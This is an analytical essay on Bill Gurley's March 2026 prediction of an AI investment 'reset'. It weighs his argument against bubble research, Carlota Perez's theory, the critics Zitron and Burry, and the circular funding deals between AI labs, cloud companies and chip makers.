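# Bill Gurley's March 2026 warning of an AI bubble and a coming reset

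## What Gurley said on CNBC, and who he is

Bill Gurley is an American venture capitalist who made his name with an early investment in the ride-hailing company Uber. On 16 March 2026 he told the US business channel CNBC that quick fortunes in artificial intelligence had drawn in speculators, and that the industry would one day face a "reset". At the time, companies that build AI models were raising tens of billions of dollars, and the largest technology companies were spending hundreds of billions on data centres to run those models.

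Investors had already been arguing about whether the AI boom was a bubble, in which prices and investment rise beyond what later earnings can justify. A bubble lasts as long as people expect further rises. Gurley thinks this is one, but the financial news service Benzinga reported that he also thinks the AI wave is real. He uses "reset" to mean lower valuations for AI companies together with a cut in AI spending.

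### The companies and their money

Gurley's central prediction is that AI companies will run out of money. What that would involve depends on the kind of company.

AI labs, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, build large models and sell access to them. They rent much of their computing power from hyperscalers, the few companies that own huge networks of cloud data centres, chiefly Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle. Neoclouds are newer companies that borrow to buy AI chips and rent out the computing power. CoreWeave signs long fixed-price contracts with customers such as Microsoft, then borrows against both the contracts and the chips it buys, as 鲍 explains in *AI泡沫破了吗？* ("Has the AI bubble burst?"). Most of those chips come from Nvidia. Users pay the labs, the labs pay the data-centre owners, and the owners pay the chip makers. Some money also flows the other way, as when Nvidia invested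 in OpenAI, which needs Nvidia's chips. Fortune's *When the music stops* (2026) criticises this arrangement as circular.

In March 2026 the leading labs were private companies that spent more than they earned, and investors covered the difference. To see how venture funding works, suppose a venture firm pays $20 million for a fifth of a startup. That price values the whole startup at $100 million, although only $20 million has changed hands. A year later, other investors pay $100 million for new shares amounting to a fifth of the company, so its valuation is now $500 million. The first firm's share has shrunk from 20% to 16%, but on paper it is worth $80 million, four times what the firm paid. The firm has not received that $60 million profit in cash, and the figure depends on the price the latest buyers accepted. If the next buyers pay only half as much for each share, the stake is worth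 $40 million and the paper profit falls to $20 million.

Venture investors will fund heavy losses for a long time because a single success can pay for many failures. Gurley gave the arithmetic in an interview with Ritholtz (2026) on the podcast *Masters in Business*. His firm loses $12 million if it puts that much into a company that fails, but it missed a thousandfold gain, or $12 billion, when it declined to invest the same amount in Google.

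Burn rate is the cash a company loses in a given period, and runway is how long its cash will last at that rate. A startup with $20 million in the bank, monthly costs of $3 million and monthly revenue of $1 million burns $2 million a month and has ten months of runway. Growth doesn't necessarily help. If revenue doubles to $2 million while costs rise to $6 million, the burn rate is $4 million and the same $20 million lasts five months. The company then needs new investors, and investors can quickly stop funding startups. When the internet bubble burst, startups that could once have raised hundreds of millions of dollars in days could raise nothing, according to 25iq's *A half dozen more things I've learned from Bill Gurley about investing* (2016). Some founders survived only because they happened to have raised a large sum just before.

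Hyperscalers are in a different position because their older businesses bring in a lot of cash. The figure to watch for them is free cash flow, which is the cash from operations left after capital expenditure (capex), or spending on long-lived assets such as buildings, chips and power equipment. A company with $100 billion of operating cash flow and $70 billion of capex has $30 billion of free cash flow. If it raises capex to $120 billion, free cash flow falls to minus $20 billion, and the company must draw on savings, borrow or sell shares. It can still report a profit that year because accountants spread the cost of a building or chip over the years it is used.

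Gurley's wording on CNBC covers two different events, either of which could set off a reset. One is a lab running out of money and possibly going under. The other is a hyperscaler building less, which it would probably do long before it had trouble paying its bills.

### The interview

Gurley appeared on CNBC's *Money Movers* during a run of interviews, having recently published a career book, *Runnin' Down a Dream*. The fullest accounts of the interview appeared the next day in Fortune (Rogelberg, 2026, *Benchmark's Bill Gurley*) and Business Insider (Mohamed, 2026, *Tech investor Bill Gurley predicts a 'reset' for the AI boom*). Five claims in these accounts are checkable, some much more than others.

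1. When people get rich quickly, others rush in to do the same, and a bubble forms. Gurley calls the newcomers "interlopers". Their arrival is easy to document, but it happens in healthy booms too. The harder thing to establish is whether they have pushed prices and investment past what the companies will ever earn.
2. "One day we're going to have an AI reset." He attached no date and no size to this. Events could bear him out, but no amount of waiting can prove him wrong, which is a serious weakness in a forecast.
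3. "We trip and run out of money on those things." It isn't obvious who "we" are or what "those things" include. Mohamed places the remark after a passage on both the labs' fundraising and the data-centre spending of the "Magnificent Seven", the stock market's nickname for Apple, Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Nvidia and Tesla. Rogelberg ties it to AI spending in general. On either account it takes in companies that live on investors' money and companies that mostly live on their own.
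4. Some 30 or 40 AI startups are losing billions of dollars a year, and they will struggle to all become profitable. The numbers come from Mohamed's paraphrase; the quoted words are that it is "harder to land the plane". If 30 startups lost just $2 billion each, the total would be $60 billion a year. Neither article names the companies, and the only labs whose finances Rogelberg describes are OpenAI and Anthropic. The count therefore needs checking before anyone leans on it. The prediction itself is a safe one, since it would come true even if the biggest labs prospered and a dozen smaller ones failed.
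5. Investors should decide at what price they would buy shares in software-as-a-service (SaaS) companies, which rent out business software over the internet, and then "start gobbling them up". This is advice, but it implies that fear of AI will push some of these shares below their worth. Two of the best-known, Salesforce and ServiceNow, had already lost more than a fifth of their value since January.

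The two articles differ on when Gurley advised investors to buy. Rogelberg's version is that they should buy after the reset, while Mohamed's is that they should buy whenever the shares reach the price they have settled on. The quotations fit Mohamed's version better, since Gurley told viewers to work out "how you back up the truck", investors' slang for buying in bulk. He had told Ritholtz something similar, that technology shares were "on sale", but declined to say that they had yet reached true value.

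Gurley also found the labs' losses alarming compared with Uber's in his day, and called them "a scary way to run a company". He was calmer about jobs. He said chief executives who announce layoffs would rather blame AI than admit to "being bloated", and he expected many more such announcements.

The headline over Rogelberg's article read "the AI bubble is about to burst—and a reset is coming", and the caption under Gurley's photograph described the reset as "coming soon". Gurley's published words don't support either. He said "one day" twice, and the closest he came to giving a date was "I do think that moment stands in front of us", which doesn't indicate how soon. Futurism's *Turn It Off and On Again* warned of a "rude awakening" based on the same quotations. Mohamed's headline, which used Gurley's own phrase about running out of money, was closer to what he said.

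His other interviews that month don't suggest that he was withholding a date. He told Ritholtz that a wave can be so big that for a while investors "can just plow in", and that the market would "eventually" become oversaturated. On 4 March, before the CNBC appearance, he answered yes when Nicole Lapin asked him whether AI was in a bubble, and complained about circular deals, in *Legendary Venture Capitalist Bill Gurley on the AI Bubble* (2026).

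### Gurley's career and his stake in AI

Gurley studied computer science, worked for the computer maker Compaq, took a business degree at the University of Texas and then joined the bank Credit Suisse First Boston as an analyst of computer companies. He recalled in McCombs School of Business' *An Interview with Venture Capitalist Bill Gurley, MBA '93* that about a year and a half into the job, he made the annual ranking of analysts that investors watch. By his own account, his call on Dell launched his career. Dell's shares then cost only six times its yearly earnings. The company built each computer to order, so it had little money tied up in inventory, and it earned a far higher return on invested capital than its rivals. Gurley later spent 13 months at Deutsche Morgan Grenfell, which led Amazon's initial public offering.

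This background matters for the warning. Most venture capitalists don't start out by studying how much capital a business consumes, and Gurley told Ritholtz that his reading in the history of investing had set him apart from them. He added that some people call him "the VC Cassandra", after the prophet of Greek myth whom nobody believed. (Cassandra was right, of course.)

Gurley joined the venture firm Benchmark in 1999. In 2011 Benchmark paid $12 million for 11% of Uber, a stake worth about $7 billion by 2019. Gurley sat on Uber's board, and *From his new home in Austin, legendary VC Bill Gurley opens up* (Mathews, 2023) describes him as a key player in pushing out its co-founder and chief executive, Travis Kalanick, in 2017. In August 2017 Benchmark sued Kalanick, alleging that he had misled the board to gain control of extra seats. The suit ended in January 2018 as a condition of an investment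 in Uber by the Japanese company SoftBank.

Journalists don't agree on what Gurley does now. Rogelberg, Mohamed and Benzinga all call him a general partner of Benchmark. According to TechCrunch's *Bill Gurley says that right now, the worst thing you can do*, he has "stepped back from active investing" in favour of his book, a foundation and a policy institute, and he told Ritholtz that he had decided to "hang up my boots in venture". Most of the disagreement arises because venture firms raise a new fund every few years, and each fund has its own partners. Mathews reported that Gurley left himself out of Benchmark's tenth fund, in 2020, but remained a partner in the earlier ones; in 2023 he still attended the firm's meetings and held ten board seats. So he is still a partner in Benchmark's older investments but has retired from making new ones, including in AI startups.

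The same division shapes his financial interests. Benchmark's 2020 fund, the one he stayed out of, has done very well from AI. Its holdings include:

- Fireworks, which runs AI models for other companies
- Mercor, which recruits experts to help train models
- Sierra, which makes customer-service agents
- Legora, which makes AI tools for lawyers

By early 2026 that fund was worth more than ten times what investors had put in. The firm's 2024 fund backed Manus, a maker of AI agents that Meta agreed to buy for $2 billion. Benchmark's current partners are not pulling back from AI. In June 2026 one of them, Everett Randle, compared the demand for running AI models to a waterfall and said the firm's portfolio companies were spending $3,000 a month per developer on Anthropic's programming tool, according to 董 in *颠覆VC常识！Benchmark合伙人：AI时代的投资估值新模式*. Public lists of Benchmark's investments include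 neither OpenAI nor Anthropic, the two labs whose losses worry Gurley.

Gurley has also criticized Anthropic's lobbying. In May 2026 he called the company "one of the most aggressive lobbying startups of all time", as quoted in Benzinga's *Bill Gurley Says Anthropic Isn't Building Software*. Readers may reasonably discount his remarks about Anthropic a little.

Neither Rogelberg nor Mohamed reports whether Gurley owned any of the software stocks he was recommending. Benchmark has backed many business-software companies, and Gurley told Mathews in 2023 that he had begun to dabble in public shares.

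His clearest personal stake in the AI boom is in Cerebras, an AI chip maker that his partner Eric Vishria brought to Benchmark. Gurley told Ritholtz that he would benefit from the investment. A cut in AI spending would hurt a chip maker early, so he stands to lose on this holding if his forecast comes true.

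## Gurley's case: real technologies attract speculation

On CNBC, Gurley mostly gave his conclusions. He had explained his reasons at greater length on podcasts, most fully to Ferriss in December 2025 (*The Tim Ferriss Show Transcripts*). Shane Parrish's interview with him, *The Mistakes Even Experts Miss* (2026), came out in June 2026, but Gurley mentions a conference "yesterday" that took place in early December 2025, so it was recorded around the same time as the Ferriss interview. Tom Bilyeu published another interview, *Bill Gurley* (2026), on 31 May 2026.

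### From quick fortunes to overspending

Gurley's argument starts with a technology that works and quickly makes fortunes for some of the people who got in early. He told Bilyeu that this had already happened in AI through huge "secondaries", in which existing shareholders of a private company sell their shares to new investors without waiting for a stock-market listing.

Other people then want the same. Gurley's main example is the special purpose vehicle (SPV), a fund that exists to buy shares in one company. A promoter who claims to have access to a sought-after startup collects money from individuals, buys the shares and takes a cut. Gurley told Ferriss that some promoters were selling SPVs without holding the shares at all, perhaps hoping to get them later. He thought ordinary investors should be very careful, because the AI investments that had already returned a hundredfold "were made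 a while ago". In the Bilyeu interview, he advised them to hold an S&P 500 index fund, since Nvidia, Microsoft and Google already make up so much of the index.

A boom of this size needs professional investors as well as small ones, and Gurley told Ferriss that professional venture investors had "zero interest" in anything other than AI. A startup in another field might find a first backer but nobody to fund the next round, so founders have a reason to move into AI whatever they think of the prices.

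The professionals have also come to accept much larger losses. Gurley told Parrish that Amazon lost two or three billion dollars before it brought in more cash than it spent, and that Uber lost about $15 billion. Both companies ended up worth far more than most people had expected. Investors talk about "power laws", meaning that a few companies keep growing partly because they are already big, and end up earning most of the money. For anyone who believes this, the usual venture bet on one big success justifies much bigger losses. *Mental Models That Change How You Think*, Podcast Digest's summary of the Parrish interview, reports that Gurley compared burn rates of a million dollars a month a decade ago with $5 billion a year now, roughly a 400-fold increase. The investors' reasoning is weak because they learned it from the survivors. If 30 companies raise money on the promise of becoming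 the next Amazon, most of them will fail to do so even if the theory is correct.

When Ferriss brought up Jeff Bezos's distinction between financial bubbles and "industrial" ones, which leave useful technology behind, Gurley said he was surprised that even companies as big as the Magnificent Seven were making circular deals. People he had asked about it compared the companies to gamblers on a winning streak, who worry less about losing.

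He was more surprised by the scale of their spending. He told Parrish that if someone had predicted five years earlier that these companies would take free cash flow of $50 billion to $100 billion a year "down near zero" to pay for capex, he wouldn't have believed it. (The description doesn't fit all seven. Ritholtz pointed out to him that Apple was paying Google for a model instead.)

Gurley has long argued about what this does to the value of the shares with Michael Mauboussin, an investment writer and former colleague at Credit Suisse First Boston. Gurley told Ritholtz that Mauboussin thinks the companies "can stop tomorrow" and the cash will come back. Gurley answers that anyone who values a company by its future cash flows now has to decide whether it really will stop spending, and whether the money it has already spent will earn a return.

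Suppose, as a made-up example, that a company could pay its owners $80 billion a year forever, and investors want a return of 8%. The company is worth $80 billion ÷ 0.08, or $1 trillion. Now suppose it first spends the whole $80 billion a year on data centres for three years and earns nothing from them. At the start of those three years, it is worth $1 trillion ÷ 1.08³, or about $794 billion. Mauboussin would be right that the cash came back, but the owners would have lost about a fifth of their money. If the data centres earned 8%, the owners would have lost nothing. If the company kept spending all its cash on data centres because its rivals were still building, its shares would be worth only what the data centres eventually earned.

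Gurley's argument ends with a correction, which is its vaguest part. He told Parrish that circular deals make a correction more likely but also delay it. He told Bilyeu that AI was "a very big wave" with "real customers buying real products", and that a correction might not come for another five years, which would be 2031.

### Why "AI is real" is no answer

Gurley complains that people assume anyone who says "bubble" doesn't believe in AI. He argues that speculators show up only when a technology is real, or at least makes people rich. This seems right to me as far as it goes, and it rebuts the claim that AI can't be in a bubble because it is useful.

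It doesn't show that there is a bubble, though. Gurley has described the link between real technology and speculation in two ways that aren't equivalent. He told Bilyeu that "only real waves cause bubbles", which is false. No new technology lay behind the American housing boom that ended in the crisis of 2007–09, which Sarkar and Wells (2026) mention in *Is There an AI Bubble?*. He told Ferriss that if the wave is real, "you're going to have bubble-like behavior". His forecast needs this second version, which doesn't establish how much of that behavior there is. Thousands of people could lose their savings in SPVs while AI companies as a group went on to earn enough to justify what investors had paid.

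Plenty of people in the business agree with Gurley. The investor Jeremy Grantham, who co-founded the fund manager GMO, wrote in March 2024 that technological revolutions from canals to the internet had each brought early hype and a stock-market bubble. In August 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told journalists that "someone is going to lose a phenomenal amount of money" on AI and that many others would make a great deal. A month later OpenAI's chairman, Bret Taylor, said that AI would transform the economy and that it was also in a bubble, according to *OpenAI board chair doubles down on CEO Sam Altman's belief* (Rogelberg, 2025). He thought the optimists of 1999 had been "kind of right" about the internet. Taylor also runs Sierra, one of Benchmark's AI holdings.

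The hedge-fund manager Bill Ackman joined them in autumn 2026. Wallstreetcn's *Ackman警告AI初创* ("Ackman warns AI startups") reports that he called AI the most transformative technology of his lifetime and said it had elements of a bubble. He said venture investors were bidding against each other for fear of missing out, and had valued one startup at $5 billion before it received the money from its Series A, usually a company's first large funding round. He advised founders to raise money now and spend it carefully, because a single blow-up could reset the market. He said companies with enough cash to last for years would survive that, unlike those that needed money within three months.

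This agreement is weaker evidence than it might seem, because most of these men are reasoning from the same few historical booms. An AI executive also risks little by saying that many AI companies are overpriced if he expects his own to be among the winners.

### Perez's theory of technological revolutions

Gurley credits the idea to Carlota Perez, a scholar of technological change, and her book *Technological Revolutions and Financial Capital* (2002). The Irish Times' *Brace for a crash before the golden age of AI* (2025) lists the five revolutions on which she rests it:

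- the industrial revolution of the late 18th century
- steam, coal and railways, from the 1830s
- steel and heavy engineering, from the 1870s
- mass production, from the early 20th century
- information technology, from the 1970s

Perez divides each revolution into two periods, each lasting 20 to 30 years according to Wladawsky-Berger (2024). During installation, entrepreneurs found companies around the new technology and venture capitalists pay for experiments. Installation ends in a frenzy, when investors chase quick gains and build more railways or power grids than anyone yet needs. A crash follows, then some years of stagnation. During deployment, the second period, the technology spreads through the rest of the economy, using what the speculators paid for. Burnett, in *Understanding Technological Revolutions*, describes the crash as the point when productive businesses take the lead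 from financiers.

Perez told The Irish Times, "I have not seen a golden age happening without a crash." But she is drawing on only five revolutions, which she chose knowing that they had succeeded. A technology that attracted speculators and then failed wouldn't be on the list, and neither would one that spread without much speculation.

AI also fits Perez's theory awkwardly. In *What Is AI's Place in History?* (2024), Perez wrote that AI is a development within the information-technology revolution, which began with the microprocessor and has already had one famous crash, in 2000. She still expects an AI bubble to burst, so on her account a single revolution can have more than one bubble. Many people who use her theory to call AI a bubble instead treat AI as the start of a sixth revolution. Creative Strategies' *The AI Bubble Question* describes this as the straightforward reading, and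 Burnett sees a sixth surge under way.

Her timetable has slipped as well. An installation period that began in the 1970s and lasted 30 years would have ended by about 2010 at the latest. In June 2022 Perez published a piece on why it had "lasted so long", and according to the summary in her *Articles and Blogs*, she mainly blamed the rise of China and a financial system detached from production. Even if those reasons are good, a period that can run 20 years over is not much use for predicting when a crash will come.

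Gurley's argument doesn't need the timetable, since he borrows only the idea that quick riches attract speculators. But five cases can't support his confidence that it always ends badly. He told Ritholtz that "we always do" go over the top.

### How prices can rise and fall without a bubble

Wang and Chen (2026), in *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?*, split the price of an asset into two parts:

P = F + B

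where P is the price, F is the value today of the cash the asset will bring in, and B is the bubble. Say that B is $20 and that investors want a 10% return. They must then expect it to be worth $22 next year. If they also think there is a one-in-five chance that it will vanish, it has to reach $27.50 in the case where it survives, because 80% of $27.50 is $22. So people who know perfectly well that they are in a bubble may still hold on, provided it grows fast enough.

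Nobody can observe F, so an analyst who finds a share overpriced may have found a bubble or underestimated the company.

Pástor and Veronesi (2009), in *Technological Revolutions and Stock Prices*, showed that F alone can produce something that looks like a bubble. They name Perez among those who attribute such patterns to irrational markets, but their own mathematical model assumes everyone is rational. In the model, a new technology appears, and nobody knows whether it will make the economy more productive. A few small companies try it while everyone else watches. If the results are good enough to justify the cost and risk of switching, the whole economy adopts it.

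Share prices in the new industry first rise because the results are good, then fall even though the technology is succeeding. While the industry is small, its failure would hurt only its own shareholders, who can protect themselves by holding other shares too. Once the whole economy is likely to depend on the technology, holding other shares no longer protects them, so investors demand a higher return, which pushes prices down.

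For example, if investors expect a company to earn $10 a year forever and want a 5% return, its shares are worth $200. Good news raises the expected earnings to $15 a year, and the shares rise to $300. Then the required return rises to 10%, and the shares lose half their value, falling to $150, without anyone having made a mistake.

Pástor and Veronesi checked the model against American railways before the Civil War and the internet from 1992 to 2005. Between 1997 and 2002, the technology-heavy Nasdaq index became twice as sensitive to the wider market, and its volatility tripled. The Nasdaq and shares on the older exchanges both hit bottom in 2002, and productivity growth then sped up. Railway shares fell further than others in the years up to 1857, soon after the railways began expanding west of the Mississippi. All of this fits the model, though a burst bubble could also leave prices more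 volatile.

They also give a reason to distrust lists like Perez's. In their model, investors never expect a fall, and they earn a fair return on average. The boom and bust appear only when historians pick out the technologies that succeeded.

The model can't rule out Gurley's account, because it leaves out what he worries about. It treats all investors as one person, so there are no interlopers, and no company in it runs out of money. But it implies that a fall in AI share prices wouldn't prove him right. The companies' later earnings would also have to fall short of what investors had paid for.

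### How often steep rises end in a crash

Greenwood, Shleifer and You (2018), in *Bubbles for Fama*, avoided choosing cases in hindsight by counting every steep rise, whatever came next. The title refers to Eugene Fama, an economist who doubts that anyone can identify bubbles in advance. They searched American industries from 1926 to 2014 for every one whose shares had returned at least 100% in two years and beaten the market by at least 100 percentage points. To exclude mere recoveries, they also required a gain of at least 50% over five years. They defined a crash as a fall of 40% or more from any point in the following two years.

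They found 40 such rises, and 21 of them ended in a crash. Across all industries and periods, the chance of a crash within two years was only 14%. They then repeated the count for smaller and larger rises, and for foreign markets from 1987 to 2012.

| Rise over two years | US cases | US cases that crashed | Foreign cases | Foreign cases that crashed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least 50% | 168 | 20% | 237 | 36% |
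| At least 75% | 77 | 36% | 153 | 42% |
| At least 100% | 40 | 53% | 107 | 50% |
| At least 125% | 21 | 76% | 74 | 53% |
| At least 150% | 15 | 80% | 51 | 67% |
| Any period, for comparison | – | 14% | – | 24% |

This is the best statistical support for Gurley's argument. The steeper the rise, the more often a crash followed. But the numbers at the bottom of the table are small, and the cases overlap. Four of the 40 American cases belong to the late-1920s boom and several more to the internet bubble.

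The same data show that it would be hard to profit from his warning. After the 40 American rises, shares rose another 7% on average in the next year but were flat over two years, about the same as the market. The industries that didn't crash gained 46% over those two years, which made up for the ones that did. Even in the 21 that crashed, prices typically rose another 30% before the peak.

Software appears in the American list three times. Greenwood and colleagues' method first flagged it in August 1978, and its shares more than doubled over the next two years. After the second signal, in October 1992, they rose 42%. After the third, in March 1999, they climbed another 59% in 11 months before collapsing, and two years after the signal they were down 36%. Software was a real technology all three times, so Gurley's rule that a real wave brings a bubble would have given two false alarms, at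 least within two years.

Greenwood and colleagues found that sales growth didn't help distinguish the American price rises that ended in crashes from those that didn't, although it had some predictive power abroad. AI's "real customers" therefore may not offer much reassurance. Better warning signs were a sudden acceleration in prices, growing volatility, many companies issuing new shares, and young companies' shares rising faster than those of old ones.

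Applying these rates to AI takes some care because they describe whole industries, including tobacco and restaurants, and individual shares swing much more widely. By Sarkar and Wells's figures, Nvidia rose from about $18 in January 2023 to $147 in November 2024, far beyond anything in the table. Greenwood and colleagues' two-year limit also excludes a correction in 2031, which Gurley thinks is possible.

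Sarkar and Wells tested 12 AI-related companies. Their method estimates how strongly each day's share price builds on the last, and looks for periods when price rises drive further rises. Older versions of the test can mistake a burst of volatility for such a period, so Sarkar and Wells adjusted theirs for volatility. They found the strongest signs in the current boom at Alphabet and the chip manufacturer TSMC. Applied to the Nasdaq of the 1990s, the method dates the start of the bubble to April 1995 and its collapse to September 2000, so a five-year wait for a collapse would have a precedent.

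But a "bubble" in this statistical sense doesn't have to end in a collapse. Sarkar and Wells place Nvidia's bubble between January and August 2024, and in March 2026 Nvidia was still the most valuable of the 12 companies. The test uses only prices, so it can't show whether earnings caught up.

Wang and Chen also looked at earnings, and concluded in May 2026 that AI was a real revolution with bubbles in some parts. They were most worried about highly valued private labs, application companies with thin profits, and speculative data-centre projects. They thought revenue and high margins gave the largest listed suppliers substantial support. Their view fits Gurley's alarm about the labs better than his alarm about the Magnificent Seven. But the two groups are connected, because part of the suppliers' revenue comes from labs that are spending their investors' money.

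## The harsher case: that demand for AI is itself inflated

Gurley thinks investors are paying too much for a real business, but some critics go further and doubt the business itself. In most bubbles, prices rise too high relative to earnings, but an economist quoted by Fortune (2026) in March thought that this time the bubble "may be in the earnings themselves". If he is right, a cloud company's shares could look cheap relative to its profits and still be overpriced, because those profits depend on customers who can pay only while investors, including the cloud companies themselves, keep funding them.

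### Zitron and Burry

The most persistent of these critics is Ed Zitron, who sells a newsletter about the finances of AI companies. In the interview *AI's Biggest Skeptic Sees a Bubble* (Bateman and Zitron, 2025), he says his interest began in November 2023, when OpenAI's board fired Altman. He says he looked for figures on what AI companies earned and lost, and found that nobody wanted to discuss them.

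He makes his main case in *The AI Demand Bubble* (Zitron, 2026), published in August after strong results from Amazon, Google and Microsoft. He disputes the press's view that their record cloud growth proved AI was paying off, and says none of the three reports its AI revenue separately. Microsoft said in one quarter that AI was bringing in $37 billion at an annual rate, then left the figure out of its next report. Zitron argues that most of the growth came from OpenAI and Anthropic renting computers, that neither lab could exist without tens of billions of dollars a year from investors, and that the cloud companies supplied much of that money themselves. On this view, cloud growth shows little more than investors' willingness to fund two labs.

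Zitron accepts that AI has users. But he told Bateman that the labs were selling their models for less than it cost to run them, and that customers' bills would soar once the labs stopped doing this. This is his strongest argument, because heavy use at a subsidized price is weak evidence of how many people would pay full price. He also said in the interview, in November 2025, that models had more or less stopped improving, but they have improved enormously since.

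Michael Burry, an investor famous for betting against American mortgages before the 2008 crisis, shared a chart of deals among Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle, Nvidia and others in a post on 19 November 2025, which Bankingnews reproduces. He predicted that people would later see it as "fraud, not a flywheel", and accused every company on the chart of "suspicious revenue recognition". He wrote that true end demand was "ridiculously small" and, as Webull quotes him, that "almost all customers are funded by their dealers".

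Burry's arguments in 2026 have been more careful. According to the Miami Herald, he points out that the hyperscalers provide about half of Nvidia's data-centre revenue, and worries about the "bullwhip effect", in which buyers who fear a shortage order more than they need. For example, if users want 10% more computing, a cloud company afraid of missing out might order 30% more chips, and the chip maker, seeing 30% growth, might expand by even more. When deliveries catch up, the cloud company has spare chips and cuts its orders, even though no user has cut back. *Michael Burry Goes After Nvidia Again* (Malik, 2026) reports that in May Burry called the surge in demand "temporary".

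The bullwhip argument doesn't require fraud or imaginary demand, and Gurley could accept all of it. One of Burry's figures is also fairly reassuring. He calculates that Nvidia would lose about 4.2% of its revenue if Microsoft cut its spending on Nvidia's chips by a fifth, so several large buyers would have to cut spending at once to do real damage.

By October he hoped stock markets would "tank hard" and stop OpenAI and Anthropic from going public, according to TechSpot's *"The Big Short" investor says he's rooting for a crash* (2026). He has been betting against Nvidia's shares since late 2025, so he stands to gain if people believe him.

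Gurley dislikes the same deals. The notes to his interview with Nicole Lapin mention circular spending "that smell[s] like Enron", the energy company that collapsed in 2001 after hiding its debts. But he also told Bilyeu that real customers were buying real products, which contradicts the claim that demand is "ridiculously small". If Gurley is right, AI companies would lose much of their valuation in a reset but keep most of their customers. Much of their revenue would disappear too if Burry and Zitron are right.

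### How a circular deal works

In the simplest kind of deal, a cloud company buys $10 billion of new shares in a lab, and the lab spends the money renting the cloud company's computers for a year. Suppose providing the computers costs $6 billion in wear, electricity and staff.

| Step | Cloud company's accounts | Lab's accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Share purchase | $10 billion less cash, $10 billion of shares as a new asset | $10 billion more cash, no revenue |
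| A year of computing | $10 billion of revenue, $6 billion of costs, $4 billion of profit | $10 billion of costs |
| End of the year | $6 billion less cash than at the start, shares still recorded at $10 billion | No cash left, but a trained model |

The sale is genuine, since the lab used the computers. But the cloud company has in effect swapped computing that cost it $6 billion for shares, and its $4 billion profit is real only if those shares are worth $10 billion. If they turn out to be worthless, it has to write off the $10 billion, leaving an overall loss equal to the $6 billion in cash it spent.

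With chips, the timing is more flattering to the supplier. A chip maker books the whole $10 billion as revenue when it delivers the chips. The lab spreads the cost over, say, five years, so the supplier reports $10 billion of revenue in a year when its customer reports $2 billion of cost. (Burry thinks buyers spread this cost over too many years.)

Suppose that in the second year the lab earns $4 billion from its own customers and has signed up for another $10 billion of computing, so it needs $6 billion from investors. If outsiders provide it, the cloud company is paid entirely with money that isn't its own, and the deal is no longer circular. If nobody does, the lab can pay only $4 billion. The cloud company's costs stay close to $6 billion because it has already built the data centre, so it loses about $2 billion on operations, and it may also have to write off its $10 billion of shares.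 When a customer fails, a supplier normally loses only sales and unpaid bills, but this one also loses its investment.

Microsoft's accounts give a small example of this. Its investments in OpenAI reduced its net income by $3.09 billion in the September quarter of 2025 and increased it by $207 million in the same quarter of 2026, according to Xinhua's *Microsoft's quarterly revenue rises 19 pct, net income up 32 pct* (2026).

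### The main deals

Gurley told Ferriss that the practice began with Microsoft's investment in OpenAI. Amazon and Google have since done the same with Anthropic, and the labs now buy from each other's backers.

| Supplier and lab | Money invested | Spending the lab has promised |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft and OpenAI | $13 billion | $250 billion |
| Amazon and OpenAI | $50 billion | $100 billion, added in early 2026 |
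| Amazon and Anthropic | $13 billion, and up to $20 billion more | At least $110 billion |
| Google and Anthropic | $10 billion, and up to $30 billion more | At least $121.3 billion |
| Microsoft and Anthropic | Up to $5 billion | At least $44.9 billion |

Zitron gives the sums that Microsoft and Amazon put into OpenAI and Google put into Anthropic in 2026. Amazon's $13 billion in Anthropic is $8 billion of convertible notes from 2023 to 2025, which Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* takes from Amazon's filings, plus $5 billion from April 2026. AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview* lists the April payment, the further $20 billion that depends on milestones, and Microsoft's share. Sean's *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (2026) reports Anthropic's minimum spending commitments from that filing. Anthropic owes these minimums even if it doesn't use the computers,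 but it pays only as the suppliers deliver them.

The suppliers have invested about $91 billion, and the labs have promised them about $626 billion. If these loops were closed, the two amounts would be about equal. Even with the conditional $50 billion, the suppliers' investments would cover less than a quarter of the spending. That counts against Burry's claim that dealers fund almost all the customers, but it also means the labs have to find around $500 billion elsewhere.

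Nvidia's deals take more forms. It agreed to invest up to $10 billion in Anthropic. It gave money to CoreWeave and also promised to buy whatever computing power CoreWeave couldn't sell, as Gurley explained to Ferriss. Its largest deal, a $100 billion investment in OpenAI announced in September 2025, was still unsigned that December, according to Sources' *Anthropic's AI bubble 'YOLO' warning*. Totals based on announcements can therefore include deals that haven't been signed.

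A supplier can also support a customer without investing in it. Cape Fear Advisors describes a company, created for this deal, that bought Google's chips and leases them to Anthropic. The leasing company owes about $35 billion, and the chip designer Broadcom has guaranteed $29 billion of that. The arrangement doesn't show up as an investment in Anthropic, but Broadcom would owe the lenders money if Anthropic stopped paying rent.

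The evidence Burry gave does not show fraud. Unlike Enron, the companies announced most of their deals, often proudly. Outsiders can still struggle to piece the deals together. Cape Fear Advisors found a $6.8 billion deal between CoreWeave and Anthropic in a CoreWeave press release but not in any of CoreWeave's regulatory filings.

### Does circular funding make a correction likelier?

According to Podcast Digest, Gurley thinks these deals both make a correction more likely and delay it, because the money produces growth that wouldn't otherwise have happened.

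The example above shows the delay. When outside investors refuse to provide the missing $6 billion, the cloud company can provide it. The lab then pays its full bill, and the cloud company again reports $10 billion of revenue and $4 billion of profit. If it does this for two years, it will have put $22 billion into the lab instead of $10 billion. If the lab then fails, the cloud company loses $10 billion in total, compared with $6 billion if the lab had failed after the first year. By then, the cloud company's reported growth will probably have encouraged it and its rivals to build more data centres.

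But the lab might earn $12 billion from customers in the third year. It could then pay for its own computing, and the supplier would own part of a successful company. The extra time would have prevented a failure. So the deals postpone a correction and increase the losses if one comes, but whether they make one more likely depends on how fast outside revenue grows in the meantime. Gurley's claim depends on that revenue not growing fast enough.

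His argument is stronger if he means that circular deals help trouble spread. On 8 October 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI's annualized revenue, its latest rate of sales projected over a full year, was approaching $50 billion. Investors had been using a figure of about $70 billion. They had scaled up OpenAI's revenue to compare it with Anthropic's, which includes sales that cloud companies make on Anthropic's behalf, while OpenAI's excludes such sales. Although OpenAI hadn't lost any sales, CoreWeave's shares fell 8% that day, Oracle's 6% and Nvidia's 3%, according to Cape Fear Advisors' *Adding It Up* (2026). The timing suggests that the report contributed to the falls but doesn't prove it.

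### How much depends on two companies

The Information's headline *Anthropic and OpenAI's Share of AI Startup Revenues Rises to 89%* gives one measure of how concentrated those revenues are. The other AI startups share the remaining 11%, which is bad news for the 30 or 40 that Gurley thinks are losing billions.

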